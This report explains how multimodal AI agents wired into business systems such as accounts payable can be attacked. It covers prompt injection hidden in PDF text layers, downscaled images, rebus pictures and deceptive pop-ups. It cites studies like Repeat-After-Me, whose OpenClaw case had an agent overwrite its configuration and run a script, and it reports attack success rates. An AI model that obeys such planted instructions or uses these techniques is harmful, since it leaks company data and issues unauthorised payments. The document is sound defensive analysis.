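# Attack surfaces of multimodal AI agents connected to business systems

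## How a multimodal business agent works and where an outsider can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A multimodal agent takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, images, screens and sound. Companies now connect these agents to their mail, finance, customer and file systems, and give them clerical work that once needed a person, such as opening documents, looking things up and sending replies. Much of that work starts with material from outside the company.

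A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can put data into it, influence it or get data out of it. A chatbot has an attack surface too, but an agent's mistakes are harder to undo. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence but not an email or a payment that an agent has already sent. Cyber security authorities from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint guide to securing agentic AI systems in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

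### An accounts-payable agent

Accounts payable is the part of a finance department that receives, checks and pays suppliers' invoices. It shows the problem clearly because outsiders write most of what it reads and its work results in payments. Suppose a company gives this work to an agent with the following connections.

| Inputs that outsiders can write to | Sensitive stores the agent reads | Ways to send something out |
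|---|---|---|
| Emailed attachments | Contracts | Email |
| Supplier-portal uploads | Supplier bank details | Payment orders |
| Web pages | Customer records | Calendar invitations |
| Recorded calls | Staff mail | |
| | The ledger | |

The agent reaches each business system through a connector, which consists of the link and credentials for that one application or data store. It searches staff mail to find out who ordered the goods, and it needs customer records because some invoices concern deliveries to a particular customer. It sends calendar invitations to arrange calls about disputed bills. Invitations also carry free text to everyone on the guest list, so data can leave the company in an invitation as easily as in an email.

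Developers already build such systems. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists accounts-payable functions that extract data from PDF or image invoices, check the invoices against purchase orders and contracts, and pay them in time for early-payment discounts. Microsoft's Payables Agent, a commercial product, has narrower powers. According to the *Payables Agent overview*, it monitors a mailbox, reads invoices and prepares drafts. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that it never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. The agent in the example can issue payment orders itself.

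### One invoice, from file to payment

A supplier scans a paper invoice and emails it. Six steps follow, and at each one it matters who can alter the data and what a person at the company sees.

1. The invoice arrives as a PDF. The sender controls everything in the file, including the picture of the page and any layer of machine-readable text behind it. A person may or may not look at it now. Microsoft's process has a supervisor review the email and the PDF before extraction starts, though Microsoft also lets users skip an email verification step for speed. Microsoft advises customers to keep the mailbox internal, so that employees forward the invoices and have the first chance to spot fraud.

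2. Software converts the file into a form that the model can take. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) compares two methods: giving the page image directly to the model, or first running a tool that recognises the text and lays it out in a structured format, which may lose some visual context. Some services do both. Anthropic's *PDF support*, which documents the Claude models, explains that the service turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it, so the model reads one invoice twice. The service may also shrink the image, as when a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels becomes one of 924 by 1,307 in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. The sender cannot change the conversion software but has already chosen what goes into it. A clerk who opens the attachment sees the original page and neither of the converted versions.

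3. The model turns the input into numbers. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual sequence: a separate encoder for each kind of data produces a list of numbers, a further stage fuses these lists into one joint representation, and the model generates its output from that. An outsider cannot edit the numbers directly but can design an image or a sound that an encoder will misread. A person sees nothing at this step. Researchers also know far more about some inputs than others. Of the 65 works whose experiments the survey tabulates, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio, which leaves recorded calls much less studied than scanned pages.

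4. The invoice joins the model's context, the body of material that the model works from when it produces its next output. The context also holds the company's standing instructions, the current task and the results of earlier actions. If the agent looks up the supplier's contract or website, those results go in as well, and whoever could write to those sources now has a share in the context. Staff rarely see it in assembled form.

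5. The model proposes a tool call, a structured request to run an operation with named arguments. Here the operation is a payment order, and the arguments are the payee, the account number, the amount and the date. Nothing has happened yet. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own: it emits the request, and other software performs the operation. Anyone who influenced the context may have influenced the arguments. A person sees the proposal only if the company has arranged for the software to stop and show it.

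6. The software executes the call with the company's credentials, and the bank receives a well-formed order from a genuine customer. The result goes back into the context, where the model uses it to choose its next action. A person may see only the ledger entry, after the money has left.

People therefore look mainly at the original file and the finished result. Reviewing drafts adds a check between the two. In the Payables Agent, for example, the supervisor sees notes explaining why the agent filled in a field as it did. But the same agent read the invoice and wrote the notes, so an invoice that deceives the agent could affect both the field and the notes.

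Microsoft's process for adding new suppliers looks more secure. When the agent creates a supplier record, the software blocks the record until a person releases it, and Microsoft notes that companies usually confirm suppliers and their bank accounts by calling the supplier's finance department. The invoice can't affect that call as long as the clerk gets the phone number from another source. Microsoft also reports testing the agent with malicious invoice content, but gives no success rate for the attacks.

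### Instructions and data in one stream

At the fourth step, the model can start to treat the contents of an invoice as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a language model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, the small units into which software divides the input. The stream contains company instructions, user requests, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier reasoning. Markers divide it into roles that label where each part came from. The model should treat material with the tool label, which covers documents and web pages, as information and never as instructions.

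Model developers train models to follow these labels. OpenAI trains its models to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and finally tool output. It reports that this training makes models more robust to malicious instructions in tool output. However, the model can still fail to apply the ranking to a particular piece of text, because following it is a learned tendency.

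Ye and colleagues looked for the reason inside the models. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a text's role from the model's internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct markers, the classifiers gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the label.

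Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with this confusion, from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The experiments used text, so they do not establish that models treat words in a picture the same way. But a scanned invoice ends up in the same context as the company's instructions, and it is labelled no more reliably than text is.

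Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An outsider places instructions in material that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides instructions in a CV for the model to approve it, and can do so without access to the system. In the accounts-payable case, a sender might add instructions to an invoice for the agent to look up other suppliers' bank details and email them to an outside address. Li and colleagues call the attack cross-modal injection when the instructions are in an image, a sound or another non-text input.

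### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote his article because he found that experienced security professionals often mistake the problem for a new form of SQL injection, a well-understood attack on databases.

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a supplier portal has a search box and builds its database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command, and perhaps extract or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command in advance with a gap for the search term, and the program passes the term separately. The database engine then treats the term only as a value to look for, so the term cannot change the command, whatever characters it contains.

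According to David C, a language model does not distinguish data from instructions, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can try to detect malicious passages, mark the untrusted parts of a prompt, or train the model to rank its sources, as OpenAI does. He sees these as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

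The comparison is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a complete fix. A company that expects one may buy a filter, assume the problem is solved and give its agent access to the payment system. David C recalls that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites but before most of them had dealt with the weakness, and he fears the same could happen again.

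He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This adapts an older term, "confused deputy", for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make a language model harder to confuse and limit the damage when it is confused. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, the task may not suit a language model. His "may never" is a judgement about the technology, not a proof, though the findings of Ye and colleagues are consistent with it. It also applies only to the model. The software that carries out the payment order is conventional and can reject the order.

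### How researchers measure attacks

Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker specified. Each study defines success in its own way. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to send out a file of secrets, and counted a success only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Another study might count an attempted upload as a success. The rate also depends heavily on the attack. Plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model, against which they succeeded 26% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the hidden text to resemble more trusted material, the rates were between 56% and 70%.

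A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and revises the attack in response, is a harder test. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks and human testers succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Rates from different studies are not directly comparable either. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety and found incompatible metrics and inconsistent assumptions about the attacker. When they ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks, the rankings hardly agreed, scoring 0.10 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Some disagreement is to be expected because the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, but a good score on one is still weak evidence of how a model will rank on another.

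### What an injection can use

Whether a successful injection does any harm depends on what the agent may do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separate four terms that everyday speech runs together:

- Authority is the full range of resources that a person or program may reach and effects that it may produce. A finance manager's authority covers the ledger, the supplier files and the company's bank account.
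- A permission is one specific operation or access that a policy allows, such as issuing a payment order to a supplier already on file.
- A grant is the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. The manager might delegate the payment of this month's invoices, up to a certain sum.
- An approval is a person's explicit confirmation, which allows one sensitive operation or widens a grant. The manager might give one for an unusually large invoice.

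An agent that has a tool may not be allowed to use it for every purpose. For example, an agent with an email function may lack permission to send a particular contract to a particular address, because access to a document does not always include permission to send it.

An injected instruction does not give an agent new permissions. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) argues from this point that an outsider can induce an agent to send documents out only if the agent has an external communication tool, whatever text reaches its context. The company has good reasons to let the accounts-payable agent read contracts and send email. If an invoice leads the agent to email a contract to a competitor, a system that checks each operation separately would allow both. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

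A misled agent can ask a manager to approve a payment it isn't authorized to make, and the manager may agree based on the agent's own description. The manager then grants the new permission, but the outsider who misled the agent has influenced the decision.

Ordinary authorisation was developed for software whose sequence of operations programmers had fixed in code, separately from untrusted data. An agent chooses its sequence as it runs, using a context that outsiders partly write. For a company that runs an agent, this raises the questions of what new routes of influence and harm open up when the agent can see, listen, and reach many systems, and why authorisation checks that have long worked for other software fail to close them.

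## Instructions hidden in images and documents

If a company checks some kinds of input to an agent less strictly than others, an attacker can use the kind with the weakest check. Suppose the company with the accounts-payable agent screens the text of every incoming email for instructions aimed at the agent, but does not screen images. A sender can put an instruction that the filter would catch into a scanned invoice. The covering note passes the filter, and the model reads the instruction in the scan. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, call this laundering a command through the weakest channel.

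In their example, a user wants forbidden information and uploads a picture of the request instead of typing it. The user is the attacker, and the model has no other task. An outsider who sends an invoice containing hidden instructions has a harder job, because a clerk has already asked the agent for something else and the model must act on the image despite the clerk's request. So the argument explains how an image gets past a filter, but not how often the model then follows the instructions in it.

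### Ways to put an instruction into a file

The simplest way is ordinary text in a picture, such as an extra line on an invoice or a sign in a photograph. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on a set of 600 images. The work concerns assistants in wearable devices. In one task the real exit was on the left and text in the scene steered the model to the right. The attack counted as a success only if the model answered "right" without attributing its answer to that text. Attacks succeeded most often when the task called for a judgement or advice, and stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant. Checking an invoice also calls for judgement, though a wrong direction is much easier to obtain than a complete payment order. (An invoice that merely states a false account number contains no instruction at all, and raises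 a different problem.)

A sender can also include text that people cannot see. Bhattarai and Vu describe a research paper containing white text on a white background, which instructs an agent to read sensitive files and send them out before it finishes summarising the paper. The text layer of a PDF makes this easy. When an office scans a document, recognition software often adds an invisible text layer so that people can search the file. The format does not require this layer to match the image, so a sender can put any text there. With a service like Anthropic's, which gives the model both the page image and the text layer, a line that exists only in the text layer would reach the model without appearing on the clerk's screen.

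A filter that checks only a document's extracted text will miss words that exist only in the page image. To find mismatches between the two, a company could render each page, run text recognition on the image and compare the recognized text with the text layer. The comparison would have to tolerate ordinary recognition errors, and it would not catch an instruction that appears in both places.

Some attacks contain no readable text. The attacker instead makes small changes to many pixels, chosen by calculation to push the model towards a particular output. Jain and colleagues give the general form. Let x be the original image, F the model and y* the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the error

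L(F(x + δ), y*)

as small as possible, while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε so that people do not notice it. Someone who has the model's internal parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the error and adjust all of them step by step. This is a white-box attack. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those parameters, so an outsider must attack their models as a black box. That means either sending many queries and learning from the answers, or optimising the image against a public model and hoping that it also works on the private one.

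*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) credits Bagdasaryan and colleagues with first showing that altered images and audio clips could make a model follow instructions encoded in them. The paper applies this idea to business-style data, using only an image to deliver an instruction that extracts the contents of the document store a model searches.

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* reports that models can read a row of pictures as a rebus, a puzzle in which images stand for words. Pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, World". Other sequences produced commands to read or delete a file. A text-recognition filter would find nothing in these images because they contain no words. NVIDIA attributes the weakness to newer designs that process image and text as one sequence with a shared internal representation, and to training that rewards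 models for solving visual puzzles. NVIDIA gives no success rates. A short command is also much easier to draw than a payment order with a payee, an account number and an amount, so the risk to the accounts-payable agent is less clear than the risk to an agent that runs code.

### How shrinking an image can reveal text

When software shrinks a large image for the model, the smaller version can contain text that a person would not notice in the original.

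Suppose software shrinks a sender's image from 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 512 by 512. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour reduction, keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block and discards the rest. A sender who knows which pixels are kept can control the entire image the model receives by changing 6.25% of the original pixels.

A person looking at the full-size image sees something closer to the average of each block. If the paper is white (brightness 255) and the sender blackens (brightness 0) the one pixel in a 16-pixel block that is kept in the reduced image, the block's average brightness is 15 × 255 ÷ 16, or about 239, which looks like slightly grey paper. In the reduced image, that block becomes a solid black pixel. Enough of these blocks can form letters that the model reads clearly but a clerk would take for a faint smudge.

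Other methods blend neighbouring pixels instead of discarding them, which makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Bicubic reduction, for example, combines 16 pixels around each point but gives some more weight than others, so a sender can concentrate on altering those.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image. When the image was scaled down, an instruction became legible to the model, but Gemini CLI did not show the user a preview of the smaller version. The agent then used a connector from Zapier, a service that links business applications, to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker.

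Trail of Bits also got the technique to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and an agent product called Genspark, among others. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received. The researchers first had to work out how each system shrank its images, which they did with test patterns.

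### Why nobody stopped the email

The agent could send out the calendar data because Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for the Zapier connector, which marked the connector as trusted and let every tool call run without confirmation. A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to notice that the agent was about to email their calendar data to a stranger while processing an image.

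Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking large ones, and that they show users exactly what the model will receive. It considers it a stronger defence to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. Software could go further and reject any email address that came from an image, regardless of the model's output.

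Google has since tightened the controls on Gemini CLI's tools. According to a security advisory that Miggo reproduces, version 0.39.1 added protections for headless use, meaning automated workflows that run without a user present. The operator must decide whether to trust the agent's working folder, and the software can restrict the agent to a list of permitted tools. These changes limit what a misled agent can do, but they do not change how images are scaled down.

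Model developers have also added defenses to their models and the products around them. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used the injections it wrote to train GPT-5.6. Anthropic added safeguards to its browser agent and tested them against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. Both efforts target prompt injection in general, not images in particular.

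### How much shrinking the attack needs

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount an image is shrunk affects whether a model can read text hidden in it. They generated 300 images, each 512 pixels square, of textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth, with text worked into the pattern. They counted a success if a model could not report the text at full size but could after the image was shrunk.

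| Size after reduction (pixels) | Average success across four commercial models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack therefore depends on the software shrinking the image drastically. The scanned A4 page in Anthropic's documentation loses only about 14% of its width and height, so the attack would rarely work on an ordinary invoice. However, the sender can submit a much larger image, which the software then has to shrink further.

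Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, gave agents tasks there, and found that the agents usually ignored the hidden instructions they noticed. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of runs but took a relevant malicious action in only 4.00%. For the agent running on GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. With the baseline images, the agents took such actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of runs, respectively.

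An attacker who revises the image after each response may succeed more often. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) reported a success rate of 84.5% for an adaptive scaling attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with an average of 32.1% for fixed images. They tested only that model, which is now old.

Ordinary image processing gave almost no protection in a separate test by Zhao and colleagues. Compression, blurring and similar steps left the attack's success rate between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without them. They then built a detector called ScaleGuard, which compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text consistently appears only in the smaller versions. ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against an attacker who had one chance to adapt to the detector, it cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 110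 clean images in the two tests, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to predict how many genuine invoices it would block. It also has to process every image ten times.

### An image that supplies the answer

A business agent is normally working on a real task when it opens an attacker's image, and a harmful action usually requires an exact tool call. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attack methods under these conditions against three commercial models. The methods obtained the required tool call between 0% and 18% of the time. Plain written instructions in the image worked best, and two methods that optimised pixels against public models never succeeded.

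The researchers suggest that the number of possible outputs is part of the reason. An attack on an image classifier only has to push the image into one of K categories. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens can produce N^L different outputs of length L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tool call 30 tokens long has 10^150 possibilities, and one wrong character in an account number makes the call useless. Small differences between the public model and the private one may be enough to make the attack fail.

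Chen and colleagues then changed the text in the image to display the output the attacker wants, such as a finished tool call, and tell the model to start its answer with it. Earlier written injections described the attacker's goal and told the model to pursue it. With the new text, the model can follow the attacker's instruction and still answer the user's question afterwards. To obtain a private fact, the attacker supplies the start of a sentence that the fact would complete. Across six models, the change in text alone raised the average success rate for tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7%.

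An automated search then improved the wording. In each of up to 50 rounds, one language model generated 32 versions, the target model responded to each, and another model scored the responses. The best version went into the next round. The researchers also kept a library of wordings that had worked before.

The two main tests each used 100 document images, with a specific question from the user about each document. The attacker could only add one line to each image. In the tool-call test, the model had access to a tool and was told to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded if the model called the exact tool with the exact arguments the attacker wanted, in the format that software would execute. In the private-data test, the system instructions contained invented personal details and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the reply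 contained the detail the attacker wanted.

| Model | Earlier written instructions, tool call | Repeat-After-Me, tool call | Repeat-After-Me, private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B-Instruct | 1% | 85% | 82% |

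The last three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, nearly all of the attack's success came from the search. Without the search, even with the library of earlier wordings, the attack produced the tool call only 6% of the time on either model, so a test that used a fixed set of images would have made both look safe.

The added line was also visible. When the researchers faded it until it nearly matched the page, success fell from 47% to zero on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced the tool call 77% of the time. A clerk checking the invoice could therefore have noticed an attack that worked on the two more resistant models, but might have missed one that worked on Gemini.

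### The OpenClaw demonstration

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They simulated an OpenClaw agent in a channel on the chat platform Discord, where an untrusted member could send it messages and images. OpenClaw's instructions to the model included a rule against following commands in outside material. The attacker wanted to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files, which the software loads into the system instructions every time the agent starts. The agent also had to do this without posting anything in the channel that might alert people.

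Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even after a long adaptive search, and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text combined with an image succeeded 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Adding an image can therefore make an attack succeed when a model's defences block text alone. The attacker controlled both the message and the image, so these rates do not measure what an image could do by itself.

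Changing the file has a lasting effect because the agent loads the new sentence at every launch as part of its most trusted instructions. That sentence could state that someone has already approved an operation the agent would otherwise refuse. The researchers then tried the attack on a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The image led the agent to overwrite the file, and after a follow-up message it downloaded and ran a malicious script.

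### What limits these results

The search used up to 1,600 queries for each image. An outsider is unlikely to get that many attempts at one company's agent unnoticed, but could develop the attack on a private account with the same or a similar model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, injections developed against Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the tool call 20% of the time in GPT-5.5 and 39% of the time in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the model stayed the same but the document and the user's question changed, the rates were 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini. Attacks developed elsewhere therefore lose a good part of their success rate, but an attacker who sends invoices to many companies can tolerate a lower rate.

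Whether the image arrives in the user's message or as the result of a tool call may matter more. The tests on commercial models put the image in the user's message. Chen and colleagues did not test images returned by tool calls, and they expect the attack to work less well there because developers train models to give tool output lower priority. A clerk might upload an invoice to the accounts-payable agent, as in the tests, or the agent might fetch it from the mailbox with a tool call.

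Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and the rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may not apply to these newer models.

None of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested worked well on all three commercial models. An instruction to treat image text as data reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. Halving the image's resolution and then enlarging it again cut the rate to 4% on GPT-5.5 but only to 57% on Gemini. The most consistent defence extracted the image's text and gave it to the model with the image, placing the text between two warnings that it was untrusted. This reduced the rate to 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini. The researchers developed the images against undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to a defence would probably succeed more often.

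### Are images an easier route than text?

Malicious instructions often get past filters more easily in images than in text, as the weakest-channel argument suggests. Until recently, though, images were less effective at getting models to act. Adaptive text attacks have succeeded against nearly every model and defence that researchers have tried, while earlier image attacks mostly failed to obtain exact tool calls from commercial models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may receive less training in following instructions from images, and so tend to treat words in a picture as part of the document. If so, images were a harder route because of how developers trained the models, not because anyone had built a defence. Repeat-After-Me made the route practical, at least for an attacker who can make many queries. In the OpenClaw test, text with an image was more effective than text alone.

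The newest developer figures on indirect prompt injection do not separate attacks in images from attacks in text. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection gave an average success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two figures for Sol differ because they come from different tests. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its own safety rules, which is a different problem from an instruction hidden in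 a supplier's file.

Fifteen attempts is also a small number compared with Repeat-After-Me. Its successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds of up to 32 queries each, or up to 544 queries in total.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat's report on an earlier system card, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent that used a graphical interface without safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. A graphical agent works from screenshots, where pop-ups and altered patches can also carry an attack, but the two environments also differ in their tasks and tools, so images may not account for the whole gap. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports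 no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios, a result that depends on both the model and a protective mode in Anthropic's products.

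## Agents that read and operate screens

Some business applications offer no connector, so an agent can only use them through the same screen that employees use. A supplier's billing portal or a bank's website may work like this. The agent looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. The accounts-payable agent could collect invoices from a supplier's portal this way, without anyone writing software for that portal.

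Everything on a web page becomes input to the agent reading it. Anthropic says that web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts can all carry malicious instructions. It adds that browser agents can take many actions useful to an attacker, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

### From a picture to a click

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, distinguish two designs. A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot. The model finds the button it wants and gives its position as coordinates, and software clicks there. The next screenshot shows the model what happened. (The page can also change between the screenshot and the click.)

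A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a numbered list of the page's interactive elements, which software extracts from the page's code. Each entry gives an element's role, such as button or text field, and its label. To download an invoice, a computer-use agent might specify a click 620 units across and 340 down, while a browser-use agent would specify a click on element 14. The list helps the agent click accurately, but the entries that Zhang and colleagues describe omit the address that a link opens, so both kinds of agent choose a button mainly by its appearance and label.

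### Clicks from a borrowed session

When an employee logs in to a web application, the application gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that the browser sends with every later request. The application uses the token to identify the employee's account and allows whatever that account may do. An agent working in the same browser sends the same token, so the application treats the agent's clicks as those of an employee who has already passed the password check and any second check. Often the agent has no separate identity that the application could record or restrict.

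A connector gives the company more control over the agent. The company can issue separate credentials for the connector, limit them to drafting payments and log their use. The tool call also includes the payee, the account and the amount, so other software can check these before the call runs. A click at coordinates 620, 340 contains none of these details, and the software that runs the agent may have no record that the button there releases a payment. The bank's website has the payment details but not the reason for the payment, so it cannot distinguish a payment that the employee asked for from one that a misleading page induced. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the employee may have intended a narrow grant, but the session carries the employee's full authority in that application.

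Where an application allows it, the company can create a separate account for the agent with fewer permissions. In October 2024 Anthropic recommended running agents that operate a computer in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the employee's own), limiting their access to sensitive data, allowing internet access only to the domains the task requires, and involving a person in sensitive tasks. A new virtual machine contains none of the employee's open sessions, but if the employee logs in to an application there for the agent, the agent can use that session.

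### What a button shows and what it does

A web page's code stores a button's label separately from its destination, so whoever writes the code can put "Continue" on a button that leads anywhere. On a desktop computer, a person can often rest the pointer on a link to see its address, but an agent that works from screenshots can't see the address unless software supplies it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier tests missed this problem because their pop-ups openly stated the attacker's goal. AdaptiveVPI, the visual prompt injection benchmark they published in November 2026, uses pop-ups that look like ordinary notices. They took screenshots of ten real websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, and gave the agent a task on each, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. They placed one of six pop-ups on the page. Two asked the agent to prove that it was human, two to sign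 in, and two to grant a permission. The pop-up's button led to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page requesting authorisation.

Combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes gave 180 pages for each of the two types of agent, or 360 in total. All the sites were local mock-ups with invented credentials and harmless files.

The researchers counted an attack as a full compromise if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the false sign-in page or granted the authorisation. They counted it as stopped if the defence raised an alarm first. The fixed attacks used the same pop-ups against every defence. The adaptive attacker knew the website, the user's task and how the defence worked, including its instructions and decision rules, but not the internal parameters of its model. This attacker could also test pages on the defended agent for up to ten rounds.

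There were 10 defence configurations for the computer-use agent and 11 for the browser-use agent. The table shows the rate of full compromise for four of them and the average across all of them.

| Defence | Method | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.0% | | 89.3% | |
| WARD-2B | Model trained to detect malicious pages | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
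| SnapGuard | Image statistics and suspicious phrases | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Comparison of each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | Examples of cautious reasoning in the agent's instructions | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Average of all configurations | | 78.2% | 91.87% | 81.4% | 91.99% |

Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed attacks, so adapting the attacks explains only part of the averages near 92%. Three simple classifiers never raised an alarm, and three sets of written warnings did not lower the attack success rate. Adaptation mattered most against the few defences that had worked, above all SnapGuard. SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, because nearly all of its alarms came from an image-complexity check, which plain borders in the browser-use screenshots set off.

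### Why detectors struggle with ordinary notices

Easy tests can overstate how well a defense works. Zhang and colleagues found that WARD-2B reduced full compromises to zero on VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious goal in plain view. But it made almost no difference against AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages.

The researchers then trained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. Full compromises under the fixed attacks fell to zero for both types of agent, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. An accounts-payable agent that stopped at most sign-in notices would be of little use, because portals sometimes log users out.

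DeAction checks whether a proposed action serves the user's task, which seems a better test. It rejected many clicks on pop-ups about notifications and browser extensions, because shopping for a television requires neither. But it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on harmless pages, compared with 5 of 60 computer-use runs.

A real sign-in notice and a fake one can look identical. When they do, a detector that examines only the screenshot must block both or neither. The browser also has the address behind the button, so conventional software could check that address against the sites the task needs before allowing the click.

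The AdaptiveVPI rates apply to small models. The main agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that a company could run on its own hardware. Pages that had worked on it also worked unchanged on two other open-weight models, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. An attacker could therefore prepare pages on one model and use them against another. Zhang and colleagues did not test a large commercial model. Also, an agent that types any text into a fake sign-in page has not necessarily given away a real password.

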